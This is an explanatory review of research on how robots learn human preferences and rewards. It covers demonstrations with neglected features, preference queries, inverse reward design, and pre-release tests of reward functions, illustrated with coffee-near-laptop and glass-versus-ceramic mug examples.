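Here φ₁(τ) is the first feature's total over the run, and β₁ is how consistently the demonstrations reflect its weight, w₁. Merker and colleagues describe β₁ as attention or care, but it can also be low because the feature is hard to control or because the person has little chance in the training scenes to show how to handle it.

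Suppose two routes are identical except that one passes 50 cm farther from the laptop. Then

P(far route) / P(near route) = exp(50 × β × w)

If β is 0, this ratio is 1 for every value of w, so the person takes each route half the time whether they are indifferent to the laptop or would be horrified by a spill on it. The ratio is also 1 if w is 0, whatever the value of β. The demonstrations therefore can't distinguish neglect from indifference, and more demonstrations given with the same lack of attention would not help.

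Partial attention causes a milder version of the problem, because the ratio depends only on β multiplied by w. A person with β = 0.5 and w = 0.04 behaves exactly like one with β = 1 and w = 0.02. A learner that assumes full attention would give the first person's preference half its true weight.

### Which features vary too much?

Merker and colleagues' method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, starts from the fact that careful control of a feature usually keeps its values close together. The robot first computes each feature's sample variance across the demonstrations. The three laptop distances have a mean of 35 cm and differ from it by −25, 0 and 25 cm, so the variance is

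(625 + 0 + 625) / (3 − 1) = 625 cm²

This number means little on its own, since the same distances have a variance of 0.0625 when measured in metres. The method scores how upright the cup is on a scale where 1 is perfectly upright. Scores of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 have a variance of only 0.0025, even though 0.90 corresponds to a tilt of about 26 degrees. The variance also depends on the layout of the table, because even a careful person will pass the laptop at different distances if the cup starts and ends in different places each time.

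To find out what counts as high variance, Merker and colleagues simulate demonstrators who attend to some features and ignore the rest. They generate 20 demonstrations for every combination of attended and ignored features, which makes 16 combinations for four features. They then repeatedly draw ten demonstrations from each set of 20 and record each feature's variance. This gives each feature two reference distributions, one for demonstrators who attend to it and one for those who ignore it.

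The robot compares the observed variances with these distributions and calculates how probable each possible set of neglected features is. Suppose the laptop variance is five times as likely under neglect as under attention, while the variance in uprightness is four times as likely under attention. If all four sets start out equally probable, the results are:

| Neglected features | Relative likelihood | Probability |
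|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 4 = 4 | 13% |
| Laptop distance | 5 × 4 = 20 | 67% |
| Uprightness | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3% |
| Both | 5 × 1 = 5 | 17% |

The robot selects the most probable set, which here contains only the laptop distance. Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the variances are independent given the features the person attended to. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that features are often correlated in practice. If the laptop sits beside a person, a demonstrator who carefully avoids the person will also keep a fairly steady distance from the laptop. The laptop distance will then look well taught, and the mistake may show only after someone moves the laptop.

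Features that don't matter also tend to vary widely, and asking about all of them would waste the user's time. Before looking at the variances, the robot uses a language model, GPT-5.2, to remove features that seem irrelevant to the task. Removing four of eight candidate features, for example, would cut the number of possible sets from 256 to 16. *Masked IRL* (2025) also uses a language model to mark irrelevant parts of a scene, working from demonstrations paired with an instruction.

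The prompt instructs the language model to keep a feature only if a typical person would expect ignoring it to commonly cause a clearly undesirable outcome, and to remove it when in doubt. This rule works for coffee near a laptop but poorly for personal preferences. An owner might want the coffee kept away from a particular bowl because it is an heirloom. If the filter removed distance from the bowl as a feature, the robot would never check how much that distance varied.

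### Asking for another demonstration

After the robot selects the neglected features, it tells the user about them with a template sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop". It then asks for more demonstrations that take those features into account. A person who cares about the laptop might now give demonstrations that pass it at 55, 60 and 65 cm.

Adding the new demonstrations to the original three would give an average of 47.5 cm, which mixes the correction with the behaviour it was meant to correct. The learning step instead gives the two sets different values of β. In the original set, β is low for the laptop and high for everything else, and in the new set it is the reverse. The learning step fits a single set of weights to both, so the weight for the laptop comes mainly from the new demonstrations and the other weights mainly from the old ones.

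The request is harder to interpret for a user who doesn't care about the laptop. If told to focus on it, they may reasonably conclude that it ought to matter and start avoiding it. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask whether the feature matters before requesting demonstrations, but they leave this for future work.

### What happened in simulation and with people

In the simulations, a robot arm carried the coffee cup. A simulated person first gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of the four relevant features, then up to five targeted demonstrations. The researchers took the 20 test runs that scored highest under the learned reward and measured their "normalised reward", which is their true reward as a fraction of the range across all test runs.

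With one neglected feature, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying did better than asking about random features in all four cases. When the neglected feature was height above the table, the reward was already high before any questions, because attending to the other three features happened to produce good heights. With two neglected features, the method still did better, by an amount that depended on the pair. It also worked with four added distractors, including the bowl, after the language model had filtered the list. These tests favour the method in one respect, because the simulated people followed the same model of attention that the learning step assumes.

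Merker and colleagues then tested the request on 12 people who guided a real robot arm by hand. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks, under three conditions. In one, the robot asked for demonstrations without guidance. In another, it first showed how it would carry the mug. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. The neglected feature was the distance from a person in one task and from the laptop in the other. The researchers also recorded which features participants said they had emphasised.

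| What participants received | Average change in normalised reward | Tasks in which they emphasised the neglected feature |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 20 of 24 |
| A run by the robot | −0.016 | 15 of 24 |
| A spoken explanation | +0.021 | 23 of 24 |

The difference between the explanation and each of the other conditions was statistically significant but small, about 4% of the range of true rewards. Watching the robot seems to have misled some participants, who emphasised only features that the earlier demonstrations had covered well. This fits Peng and colleagues' earlier finding that people struggle to identify the cause of a failure from the failed run alone.

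The gain with explanations depended on the reweighting, which the main analysis applied only in that condition. Without it, the same demonstrations changed the reward by −0.017, about as much as in the other two conditions. When the researchers applied the reweighting to all three conditions, the remaining differences were not significant. The explanation may therefore have helped mainly by justifying the assumption that people had attended to the named feature.

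The robot can select the neglected feature without talking to anyone, so it could also reweight silently. Merker and colleagues object that the robot would then be assuming people had paid attention when nobody had verified it. The study is also too small to show that silent reweighting works equally well, because a moderate difference could easily go undetected with 12 participants.

The explanation was ambiguous. Some participants took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, and moved closer than they had in the other conditions. Others tried to stay as far away as possible. As a result, participants' average distances from the laptop varied more with an explanation than without one, while the overall average barely changed.

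That result also suggests a problem with pooling demonstrations from several teachers. If one person always stays 10 cm from the laptop and another always stays 60 cm away, each is consistent, but their combined data have high variance. The robot would infer that the teachers had neglected the laptop, when they had disagreed about how far to stay from it.

Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce participants' workload. Five of the 12 preferred the explanation, five preferred seeing the robot's run, and two preferred no guidance. Some who liked seeing a run said it gave them a specific path to correct.

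### Choosing between two runs

Asking for another demonstration makes more work for someone who has already struggled to demonstrate everything at once. In their follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues use preference queries instead. The robot uses its diagnosis of the earlier demonstrations to choose two runs to show the user, who picks the better one.

The standard approach starts from the weights that the demonstrations suggest and the uncertainty around them. But if the user neglected a feature, standard reward learning may assign it a weight near zero with high confidence. The robot then uses its first questions to correct that mistake.

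The follow-up replaces this starting point with what Merker and colleagues call an informed prior. They summarise the evidence from the demonstrations as a bell-curve distribution over the weights, then edit it separately for well-taught, underspecified and irrelevant features. In the following invented example, the number after ± is the standard deviation:

| Feature | Diagnosis | Weight suggested by the demonstrations | Weight in the informed prior |
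|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop | Well taught | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 0.6 ± 0.1 |
| Distance from the person | Underspecified | 0.0 ± 0.1 | Any allowed value |
| Distance from the apple | Irrelevant | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0.0 ± 0.1 |

The method keeps the laptop estimate, discards the misleading estimate for the person, and moves the apple's weight to zero. To decide how firmly to hold it there, the researchers ask the language model ten times whether the feature matters. If the model answers no nine times, the precision (1 divided by the variance) is 0.9 times the typical precision of the well-taught features. Here that is 0.9 × 100 = 90, a standard deviation of about 0.105.

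For each question, the robot chooses the pair of runs with the highest expected information gain, meaning the pair whose answer should reduce its uncertainty about the weights the most. Suppose the weight on distance from the person is equally likely to be zero or very high, and two runs differ only in that distance. A user with a weight of zero picks either run half the time, while a user with a very high weight always picks the farther one. If the user picks the nearer run, the weight must be zero. If the user picks the farther run, the probability of a high weight rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The average gain is

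H(0.75) − ½H(0.5) − ½H(1) ≈ 0.81 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.31 bits

where H(p) is the uncertainty about a choice that goes one way with probability p. A pair that differs only in distance from the laptop would reveal nothing about the person, and little about the laptop because the robot already has a good estimate of that weight. The informed prior therefore steers the questions towards the neglected features without a separate rule.

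### How much the better starting point helps

The researchers compared the methods in two simulated scenes, one with a coffee cup and one in which the arm carried a sharp utensil near a stove and a person. Across 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the informed prior outperformed the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in the stove scene, when the simulated teacher had neglected both the distance from the person and the direction in which the utensil pointed. Because this was the best of many comparisons, the averages are a better guide to what to expect.

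A version that corrected only the irrelevant features did better than the standard method but worse than the full informed prior. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from discarding what the demonstrations wrongly suggest about neglected features. Without the edits, the bell-curve summary did worse than the standard method, so the gain came from the edits.

If the robot wrongly labels a well-taught feature as underspecified, it discards a good estimate and has to recover it by asking questions. In the coffee scene, the robot made this mistake with at least one feature when the simulated teacher had neglected only the height above the table.

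The opposite mistake may be harder to notice. If the robot labels a neglected feature as well taught, it keeps the misleading estimate and is unlikely to ask about that feature. If the language model labels the heirloom bowl irrelevant, the prior keeps the bowl's weight near zero and the robot tends to ask about other features. The user's answers could still correct either error, but only if the robot happened to show runs that differed in the mislabeled feature.

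Merker and colleagues also ran the highest-ranked simulated runs on a real arm carrying a knife in a kitchen with a cat. When the initial demonstrations had neglected the cat, the standard method brought the knife substantially closer to it than the informed prior did. The test also exposed a weakness in one feature, the robot's distance from the stove, which was measured from the centre of the cooktop. The robot's hand could therefore pass close to the stove's edge and still count as far enough away, and finding the right weight for the feature would not fix this.

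### Why telling people where to look can backfire

The robot can also tell the user which neglected feature to focus on when comparing the two runs. The learning step then assumes that the user ignored everything else, so each answer gives clear information about that feature but none about how to weigh it against the others.

In the simulations with one neglected feature, explanations combined with the informed prior helped at first, but the reward peaked after a few questions and then declined. With explanations and the standard prior, the reward leveled off below the reward reached without explanations, even though the features named in them were correct.

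Merker and colleagues attribute the decline partly to a limit on the weights, whose squares can add up to at most 1. Suppose the true weights are 0.8 for distance from the laptop and 0.6 for distance from the person, and the robot has already learned the laptop weight correctly. The user then answers many questions while thinking only about the person, and the robot's estimate of that weight climbs to 0.9. This forces its laptop weight down from 0.8 to at most √(1 − 0.81), or about 0.44. The user would give up 0.75 cm of distance from the laptop to gain 1 cm from the person, but the robot would now give up at least 2 cm.

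The obvious fix is to widen the user's focus as the neglected feature becomes clearer. Merker and colleagues have not tested when to do this or whether changing the instructions partway through would confuse people.

Explanations worked better in a study with 12 new participants than in the simulations. The participants compared simulated coffee-carrying runs, using both priors with and without an explanation, and answered ten questions for each of two tasks. The informed prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward. Each helped by a similar amount alone, and combining them worked best. One likely reason explanations helped more in this study is that the simulated users could weigh every feature properly without help, while real people had more to gain from being told where to look.

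Participants found the questions easier to answer with an explanation and reported a lower workload, about 17 on a 100-point scale compared with 25 without one. They did not significantly prefer the explanations overall. One wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features personally. These comments point to the same problem that appeared in the simulations, though it did not outweigh the benefit over ten questions.

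Merker and colleagues also compared these participants with the people in the first study who had explained their demonstrations aloud. Choosing between runs was much less physically demanding, with an average rating of 3.8, compared with 31.7 for giving demonstrations. The difference in overall workload was not significant, and the comparison was between separate groups doing different tasks.

### Preferences that nobody listed

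Both studies with people made the problem easier than it would be in a home. The researchers told participants every objective in advance, including staying away from the laptop and from people, and reminded them before each condition. Whenever the robot named a neglected feature, it was the right one because the researchers had supplied it. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the explanation, but it meant that neither study tested a preference nobody had listed.

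The studies also did not test the detection step on demonstrations from their participants. The first study combined each person's new demonstrations with a fixed initial set, and the second used a simulated demonstrator. The evidence that variance can identify neglected features therefore comes from simulated people, who either paid full attention to a feature for the whole session or ignored it throughout. A real person might watch the laptop for the first half of a run and forget it in the second.

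The method would have trouble with an owner who doesn't count glass vessels as mugs. Material would have to be on the list of features, and the language model would have to decide that a typical person cares about material when asking for a mug. If every demonstration used a ceramic mug, the variance of material would be zero. Unless the reference distributions accounted for the lack of glass, the robot could then conclude that the owner had taught this feature carefully, when the owner had never had a chance to show a preference.

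The method is better suited to preferences that most people would recognise but find hard to demonstrate consistently, such as keeping coffee away from a laptop. If the robot asked, someone who had neglected this preference would probably agree at once that it mattered.

### When importance depends on the situation

Variation can also be deliberate. Suppose the demonstrator passed the laptop at 10 cm with an empty cup, 35 cm with a half-full one and 60 cm with a full one. The variance is still 625, but this person paid close attention and followed a sensible rule of keeping fuller cups farther from the laptop. A single weight on laptop distance cannot express that rule, and a robot that looked only at the variance might report that the person had neglected the laptop.

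Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, model this by changing the feature before applying a weight to it. Their calibrated feature takes both the original value and the rest of the scene into account. A simple version for a stove would be

calibrated distance = 1 − h(1 − d)

where d is the distance from the stove and h is its heat, both on a scale from 0 to 1. When the stove is off, the result is 1 at any distance, so moving away gains nothing. At full heat, the result equals d, so every centimetre counts. The weight can then represent how much the user cares about protecting the robot's hand from heat, whatever the temperature happens to be.

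The method learns the relationship with a neural network instead of a fixed formula. It shows the user two scenes and asks whether the robot respects a particular feature better in one of them or equally in both. For example, a robot holding a full cup close to a laptop respects the distance from the laptop less than one holding an empty cup in the same place. If the stove is off in both scenes, the user can say that they are equal, which teaches the robot that distance from the stove doesn't matter when it is off. The robot then learns from ordinary preference queries how to weigh the calibrated features against each other.

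The network can learn, without being told, which part of the scene changes a feature's importance. In the simulations, it had to learn which mattered of the 23 numbers describing each scene, including positions, stove heat and the fullness of a cup. When only one feature depended on context, the method was up to 15% more accurate than the best alternative after five to ten preference queries. However, the researchers assumed that the user could identify that feature, and they directed all 100 preliminary questions at it. The advantage was smaller when all three features depended on context and the questions were split evenly among them.

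Unlike the studies with neglected features, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues had 12 participants teach their own preferences. Participants answered 100 questions about how far a robot carrying a utensil should stay from a person, and another 100 about its distance from a stove. They then rated the trained versions without knowing how many answers each was trained on. Even the versions trained on 25 answers matched participants' wishes significantly better than the unadjusted feature. Average ratings improved further with 50 answers but levelled off after that.

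The participants' preferences differed. For distance from the person, six shared a broadly similar preference, while the other six had five different variations. For the stove, seven agreed and the other five each wanted something different. A manufacturer could start with the most common preference, as Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest, but would have to adjust it for about half of these users.

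The researchers had already chosen the features and the conditions that might affect them, so this study did not test whether a system could discover a missing feature either. The method also performed poorly when a condition could take any value and the scenes in the questions were chosen at random. In the simulations, it failed to learn that distance stops mattering when the stove is off or the cup is empty. With a full cup, it gave nearly every position a low score for laptop distance, including positions far enough away to be safe.

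## Can designers find hidden preferences before release?

A manufacturer has to decide whether a robot is ready before any owner has taught it anything. At that stage, the manufacturer has a reward function, some test environments, and designers it can question. Some methods for finding hidden preferences treat the reward function as evidence of what the designers wanted. Others show designers situations they had not thought of, or test the finished system.

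### The stated reward as a clue

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to encounter dirt paths and grass, so she rewards it for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which her reward function doesn't account for. If the robot follows that function literally, it may drive straight into the lava.

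A reward function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in every scene Alice considered, because none of them contained lava. Her failure to include the penalty is therefore no evidence that she doesn't mind lava. Inverse reward design turns this argument into a probability model. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward w̃ if it produces good behaviour in the training environment M, as judged by the true reward w*:

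P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

Here φ̃ lists the average feature totals of a robot that follows w̃ in M, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

P(w* | w̃, M) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*)

Z(w*) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written. Without it, the formula would favour any w* that gives high scores to all behaviour.

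Suppose a factory has one ceramic mug 1 m away and another 3 m away. The designer's reward deducts a point per metre and gives glass a weight of 0. Before processing this reward, the robot's software assigns equal probability to true distance weights of −1 and +1, and to true glass weights of −5, 0 and 5. Afterwards, with β = 1, the probability that the true distance weight is −1 rises from 50% to 88%. The three glass weights stay at one third each, because they all lead to the same behaviour in a factory without glass.

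The robot still has to act on this uncertainty. Suppose the distance weight is −1 and the robot is in a home with a glass vessel 1 m away and a ceramic mug 3 m away. The average glass weight is 0, so the glass vessel has an average score of −1 and the ceramic mug scores −3. A robot that maximises the average score would bring the glass vessel, just as if the designer's 0 had been correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the behaviour with the best worst-case score over a sample of possible rewards. The glass vessel's worst-case score is −6, so the robot brings the ceramic mug.

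Worst-case planning has a problem of its own, which is that the result can depend on how engineers encode a feature:

| How material enters the reward | Worst case for the glass vessel | Worst case for the ceramic mug | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass counts as 1, ceramic as 0 | −6 | −3 | Ceramic |
| Ceramic counts as 1, glass as 0 | −1 | −8 | Glass |
| Ceramic counts as 0, glass as −1 | −6 | −3 | Ceramic |

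The owner's possible preferences between the two materials are the same in all three rows. The last row measures material relative to the factory, where everything was ceramic. Measuring features relative to their training average worked best in an initial comparison by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. With this method, the robot defaults to the behaviour seen in training and treats departures from it as risky.

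Tests of inverse reward design used grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps also had lava on 5% of their squares. A robot that combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning entered the lava less often than one that followed the designer's reward literally. It also did so when it had no lava detector, only 50 noisy measurements of each square. The problem was much harder for both robots when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. A vision system that labels every glass vessel "mug" before the reward function scores the vessel would cause a similar problem.

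Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case planning makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. The robot would pass up a glass mug even if its owner likes glass. The researchers' model also assumes that designers make simple random errors, whereas forgetting a whole material is a systematic error. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to using the remaining uncertainty, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) combined the approach with active learning.

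### What the designer expected to happen

Inverse reward design assumes that a single true reward applies both in the environment the designer had in mind and in the one where the robot operates. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, show that there may be no such reward. In their example, a robot can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. If the supervisor mixes up the switches, any reward that looks right to the supervisor will send the robot to the unsafe state.

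The supervisor has the same expectation with either wiring, which is to reach the safe state and avoid the unsafe one. Mechergui and Sreedharan therefore try to recover expectations instead of a reward. They define an expectation as a limit on how often the robot visits a set of states, such as zero for a state to avoid and above zero for a goal. A reward is misspecified if it appears to meet every expectation in the task as the person pictures it, but the real robot could maximise it and still violate one.

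Their algorithm starts with that picture and the reward the person wrote. It lists the states that no best policy would visit in the imagined task, since any state the person wants avoided must be among them. It also lists the states that every best policy would visit, which must include the goals. It then looks for a way for the real robot to visit everything on the second list and nothing on the first. If there is none, it asks the person about the states that cause the conflict, with questions such as "do I need to avoid s?", and tries again.

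Suppose the designer imagined a kitchen with ceramic mugs, so "holding a glass vessel" is on the list of states the robot would never visit. In a home with only glass mugs, the robot can't deliver one without entering that state, so the algorithm would correctly ask whether it has to avoid holding glass. But if there is a ceramic mug farther away that the robot can fetch as the designer imagined, it will do so without asking, even if the owner would have preferred the nearer glass mug.

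In five kinds of grid world with simulated users, the algorithm asked an average of 1.4 to 14.25 questions per problem, depending on the grid, with the highest average on a grid of 121 squares. It took less than five minutes even on the largest grids. The algorithm is guaranteed never to choose a policy that violates an expectation, provided that the software already has an accurate model of how the person pictures the task and the person answers correctly.

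Mechergui and Sreedharan also report that inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. But they left out the method's probability calculation and instead rewarded every state on one list and penalised every state on the other. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how the original method would have performed.

### Choosing the next test scene

A designer who watched the robot deliver a glass vessel might realise at once that material matters. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes software for finding scenes that might prompt this kind of realisation. According to the paper, engineers already write a reward, test it until something goes wrong, then revise it and test again, sometimes after release. The software speeds up this process by choosing the next scene to test. Unlike the adversarial training that Abdel Sadek and colleagues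 proposed, it doesn't need a correct reward to do so.

It uses the probability model from inverse reward design to track which true rewards are still plausible. It then shows the designer the scene with the highest expected information gain, the measure that Merker and colleagues used to choose pairs of runs. Suppose the owner's bonus for ceramic is equally likely to be 0 or 5. A scene with two ceramic mugs has an expected gain of 0, because both bonuses lead to the same choice. The home with glass at 1 m and ceramic at 3 m has an expected gain of one bit if the designer responds without error, because the two bonuses lead to different choices.

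The designer can revise the reward so that it works in every scene so far, or write a reward for the new scene alone. If the designer writes a new reward for each scene, the software treats each one as separate evidence about the true reward, as in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018). According to He and Dragan, that paper found this less of a burden on designers.

He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. They compared it with choosing scenes at random and with choosing the most crowded ones. With simulated designers, the scenes the method chose led to significantly better rewards than either alternative. Some of these scenes looked easy, including one with only two other cars on the road, where the current reward led to a crash.

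They also recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who wrote rewards over four rounds with each method. The researchers checked the resulting driving for seven kinds of violation, including collisions and leaving the road. Rewards from the informative scenes led to the fewest violations. Several scenes that the experts rated as clear edge cases involved no violation, because the car narrowly avoided hitting something. A manufacturer that searched only for broken rules would have missed these scenes, and would probably miss hidden preferences too, since no rule is likely to mention something like glass mugs.

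The search covers only scenes that the developers' simulator can produce. He and Dragan warn that a robot may fail unexpectedly if the scenes available during development differ greatly from those it meets later. If the simulator includes glass vessels, the method is likely to select a scene with one, because the software is still uncertain about glass. If every object in the simulator is ceramic, the search will not reveal the problem before release.

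### Labelling imaginary behaviour

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes ReQueST, a method in which people judge behaviour that no robot has yet carried out. ReQueST first trains a model of what scenes look like and how actions change them. It then generates imaginary runs, and the user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A group of neural networks learns to predict these labels, which determine the reward.

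ReQueST composes four kinds of run:

- runs on which the networks disagree most;
- runs with the highest predicted reward, which may expose an exploit;
- runs with the lowest predicted reward, which add examples of danger;
- runs that are least like those the user has already labelled.

In one test, an agent had to cross a square to a goal without entering a trap. During training it started in the corner far from the trap, but in the final test it started in the corner near it. Two comparison methods collected feedback only on behaviour the agent had carried out from the training corner. They recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe states without sending the agent into the trap during training, and its agent never entered the trap in the test.

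All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the software could already generate the new situations. In the navigation test, ReQueST could place the agent anywhere in the square, including the trap. In another test, the training environment contained only the handwritten digits 5 to 9 and the final test used 0 to 4, but the image generator had learned from all ten digits. These results show that ReQueST can find important cases that nobody has labelled, but only if its generator can produce them, and a generator trained in an all-ceramic factory might never produce a glass mug.

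Developers can encourage stranger examples by giving less weight to realism. ReQueST chooses the run τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J is the score for one of the four purposes, p is how likely the run is under the learned model, and λ sets the importance of realism. In the navigation test, the method needed λ = 0 to succeed. In a car-racing game, it did best when the runs stayed realistic. Reddy and colleagues point out that people may find unrealistic images hard to interpret. A half-transparent object that looks partly like a mug and partly like a bowl would be new to the reward model, but a designer's label for it might mean very little.

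### A driving test for robots

A manufacturer also needs a way to decide whether a robot is ready for release. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) proposes a short set of questions, similar to a driving test, to check whether a robot's behaviour would be optimal under the tester's reward. The tester doesn't have to learn the robot's whole reward, only whether it leads to acceptable behaviour.

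Each question compares a better option with a worse one. If x is the difference between their features and w′ is the robot's list of weights, the robot passes when

w′·x > 0

In principle, the test compares the best actions in every state with all the worse ones. Many of these comparisons are redundant, so software can remove them without weakening the test. In a small grid world where a robot has to reach a green square without entering water, two questions are enough. One checks that the robot prefers finishing to wandering over white squares, and the other checks that it prefers white squares to water.

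The proof assumes that the robot consistently maximises some reward and that this reward is a weighted sum of features the tester also uses. If the tester can only ask the robot what it would do in particular states, exact verification is impossible, because a robot whose policy involves chance might act differently next time. Brown and colleagues offer several rules for choosing which states to ask about, but a misaligned robot can pass the resulting tests.

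In the mug example, suppose the tester wants a robot for an owner with a ceramic bonus of 5. The factory test checks whether the robot prefers a ceramic mug 1 m away to one 3 m away. Any robot that dislikes walking will pass, whatever its ceramic bonus. A test based on the home scene would also check whether the robot prefers a ceramic mug 3 m away to a glass one 1 m away. With the usual penalty for walking, only a robot with a bonus above 2 would pass. This one comparison catches the error, but the tester has to include a scene with glass to make it.

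If the tester cannot write down a reward, software can collect a person's preferences between runs and build a test from them. In a driving simulation with a simulated person, a six-question test drawn from 100 preferences classified every robot correctly. In an initial pilot, a test built from real people's preferences was 72% accurate. At that accuracy, a manufacturer could use the test to help decide which robots need more attention, but not to approve one for release.

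Brown and colleagues also prove that two specially built environments are enough to check approximate alignment in an unlimited number of others. This requires that the tester can build any environment and see the robot's entire policy in each, and that all the environments share the same set of possible states. A tester who never thought of glass might leave "holding a glass vessel" out of that set, and the guarantee would then not cover it.

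### Looking inside a learned reward

A behavioural test can miss a reward function that works for the wrong reason. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, inspect the reward function directly. They first make a saliency map, which shows how strongly each part of an image affects the predicted reward and so suggests what the function depends on. They then alter the image by hand to check this.

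In one grid world, an agent earned 1 point for covering a goal square and nothing otherwise. A neural network learned to predict the points from examples of an expert's behaviour. A saliency map suggested that its predictions did not depend on where the goal had been before the agent's last move, although the true reward does. Michaud and colleagues suspected that the network predicted a reward whenever no goal was visible, because an agent that reaches the goal covers it.

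With the goal removed from the image, the network predicted a reward close to 1 instead of 0. When shown an agent covering one of two goals, it predicted about 0 instead of 1. With many goals in the scene, it predicted a negative reward. The network had been accurate in training for a reason that had little to do with reaching the goal.

Even so, a policy trained on this faulty reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward in a new environment with two goals. Michaud and colleagues point out that it would fail if the environment contained an object that removed every goal, because the network would reward the agent for using that object. Inspecting a reward can therefore show what it depends on without showing whether that dependence will change the agent's behaviour.

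In the video game Seaquest, the network predicted points mainly by watching the score display. When the researchers removed the display, the predictions became much noisier, but a policy trained on them still scored 540, which was 58% of the score of a policy trained on the true reward without the display. With the display present, the policy trained on predictions scored 712, which was 41% of the score of the policy trained on the true reward. Relying on the display was a real fault, but removing it lowered the score less than the saliency map might lead a designer to expect.

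A designer could use the same approach for the mug by changing the object in a kitchen image from ceramic to glass and watching the predicted reward. If the prediction stayed the same, that would show that the reward did not depend on the material. This would be right for some owners but not others, so the test cannot determine whether the reward needs fixing. The test also requires a reward function, which a robot trained only by imitation doesn't have. Michaud and colleagues warn that the tools may not reveal every problem and so can create a false sense of security.

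### Training two explanations at once

Designers can also train a system to keep several explanations of its data instead of settling on one. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of photographs in which cows always stand on grass and camels on sand. One classifier could identify the animal and another the background, and both would label these photographs perfectly. A single labelled photograph of a cow in the desert would show which classifier is right.

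A method called DivDis trains a neural network with two or more outputs, called heads. Every head must label the training images correctly, but training also pushes the heads to make statistically independent predictions on unlabelled images from a new setting. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because two heads could rely on the same feature and give opposite answers. After training, a person labels a few of the images on which the heads disagree most, and the system keeps the head that labels them most accurately.

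One experiment trained networks on photographs in which every water bird appeared over water and every land bird over land, then tested them on new images that included the missing combinations. DivDis was 82.4% accurate on its worst combination of bird and background. An ordinary pair of independently trained networks was 34.8% accurate on its worst combination, which is worse than guessing. With only 4 labels from the new images, DivDis also beat two methods that used 128.

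DivDis did not always have the advantage. On a standard dataset of faces, it reached only 55.0% accuracy for the worst group. An earlier method reached 81.1% when tuned with labels for every group, but only 40.6% without them.

Suppose a factory robot learns to fetch ceramic mugs and leave steel bowls. One head might learn "mug-shaped" and the other "ceramic". The heads would disagree on unlabelled photographs of homes with glass mugs and ceramic bowls. But an owner who wants mugs that aren't glass needs a test for both shape and material, and neither head has one. If this owner's only label is that a glass vessel is not a mug, the system will keep the "ceramic" head and may start fetching ceramic bowls.

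More heads could help, since 20 covered the range of straight-line rules that fit the data in a simple two-dimensional task. However, a head for "mug-shaped and not glass" would agree with the "mug-shaped" head about most objects, and the training penalises such overlap. DivDis is therefore better at separating features that occurred together in the factory than at finding a small exception to a rule.

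### A material that nobody recorded

If the designers record only shape and distance, inverse reward design won't make the robot uncertain about glass, because glass adds no unfamiliar feature. Replacing ceramic with glass doesn't help He and Dragan's search, and no question in Brown and colleagues' test can distinguish a ceramic object from a glass one.

Camera images may still contain the missing information. In the lava experiment, the robot had no lava detector, but inverse reward design still helped because lava looked different in the robot's raw measurements. ReQueST and DivDis can also work from images. But people have to notice the relevant difference when they label an image, and a designer who sees a glass mug may label it only as a mug.

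If a designer notices that material matters, He and Dragan's software can add it as a feature and then recalculate what all the earlier rewards imply. Rewards written for an all-ceramic factory would correctly leave the weight on glass undetermined. The software cannot add the feature by itself, so the repair depends on a scene that makes the designer think of material.

### When the designer gives the wrong answer

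Even a perfect search for informative scenes can go wrong if the person answering doesn't share the owner's preferences. For example, He and Dragan's method might show the home scene to a designer who counts glass vessels as mugs. The designer could then revise the reward so that the robot takes the nearer object.

Before the designer answered, a cautious robot would bring the ceramic mug because it was uncertain about glass. Afterwards it confidently brings the glass vessel, even to an owner who calls that vessel a cup. The method found the right question, but the designer's answer removed the uncertainty that had protected this owner. A driving test based on the designer's reward would then pass this robot and fail one that had learned the owner's preference.

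The experiments give little idea of how often this would happen. In most of them, the researchers score the result using the same reward or expectations held by the simulated person who answers the questions. The experts in He and Dragan's study were real people, but the researchers scored their work mainly on things drivers largely agree about, such as collisions.

A manufacturer could ask several prospective owners about the same scene. If 40% of owners exclude glass, a random panel of five has about a 91% chance of including both views. If only 5% exclude it, the chance falls to about 23%, and the manufacturer would need around 45 people to raise it to 90%. When the panel disagrees, as people often do about household words, the designers have good reason to leave the weight on glass undecided at release. They can do this only if someone has shown the panel a glass vessel.

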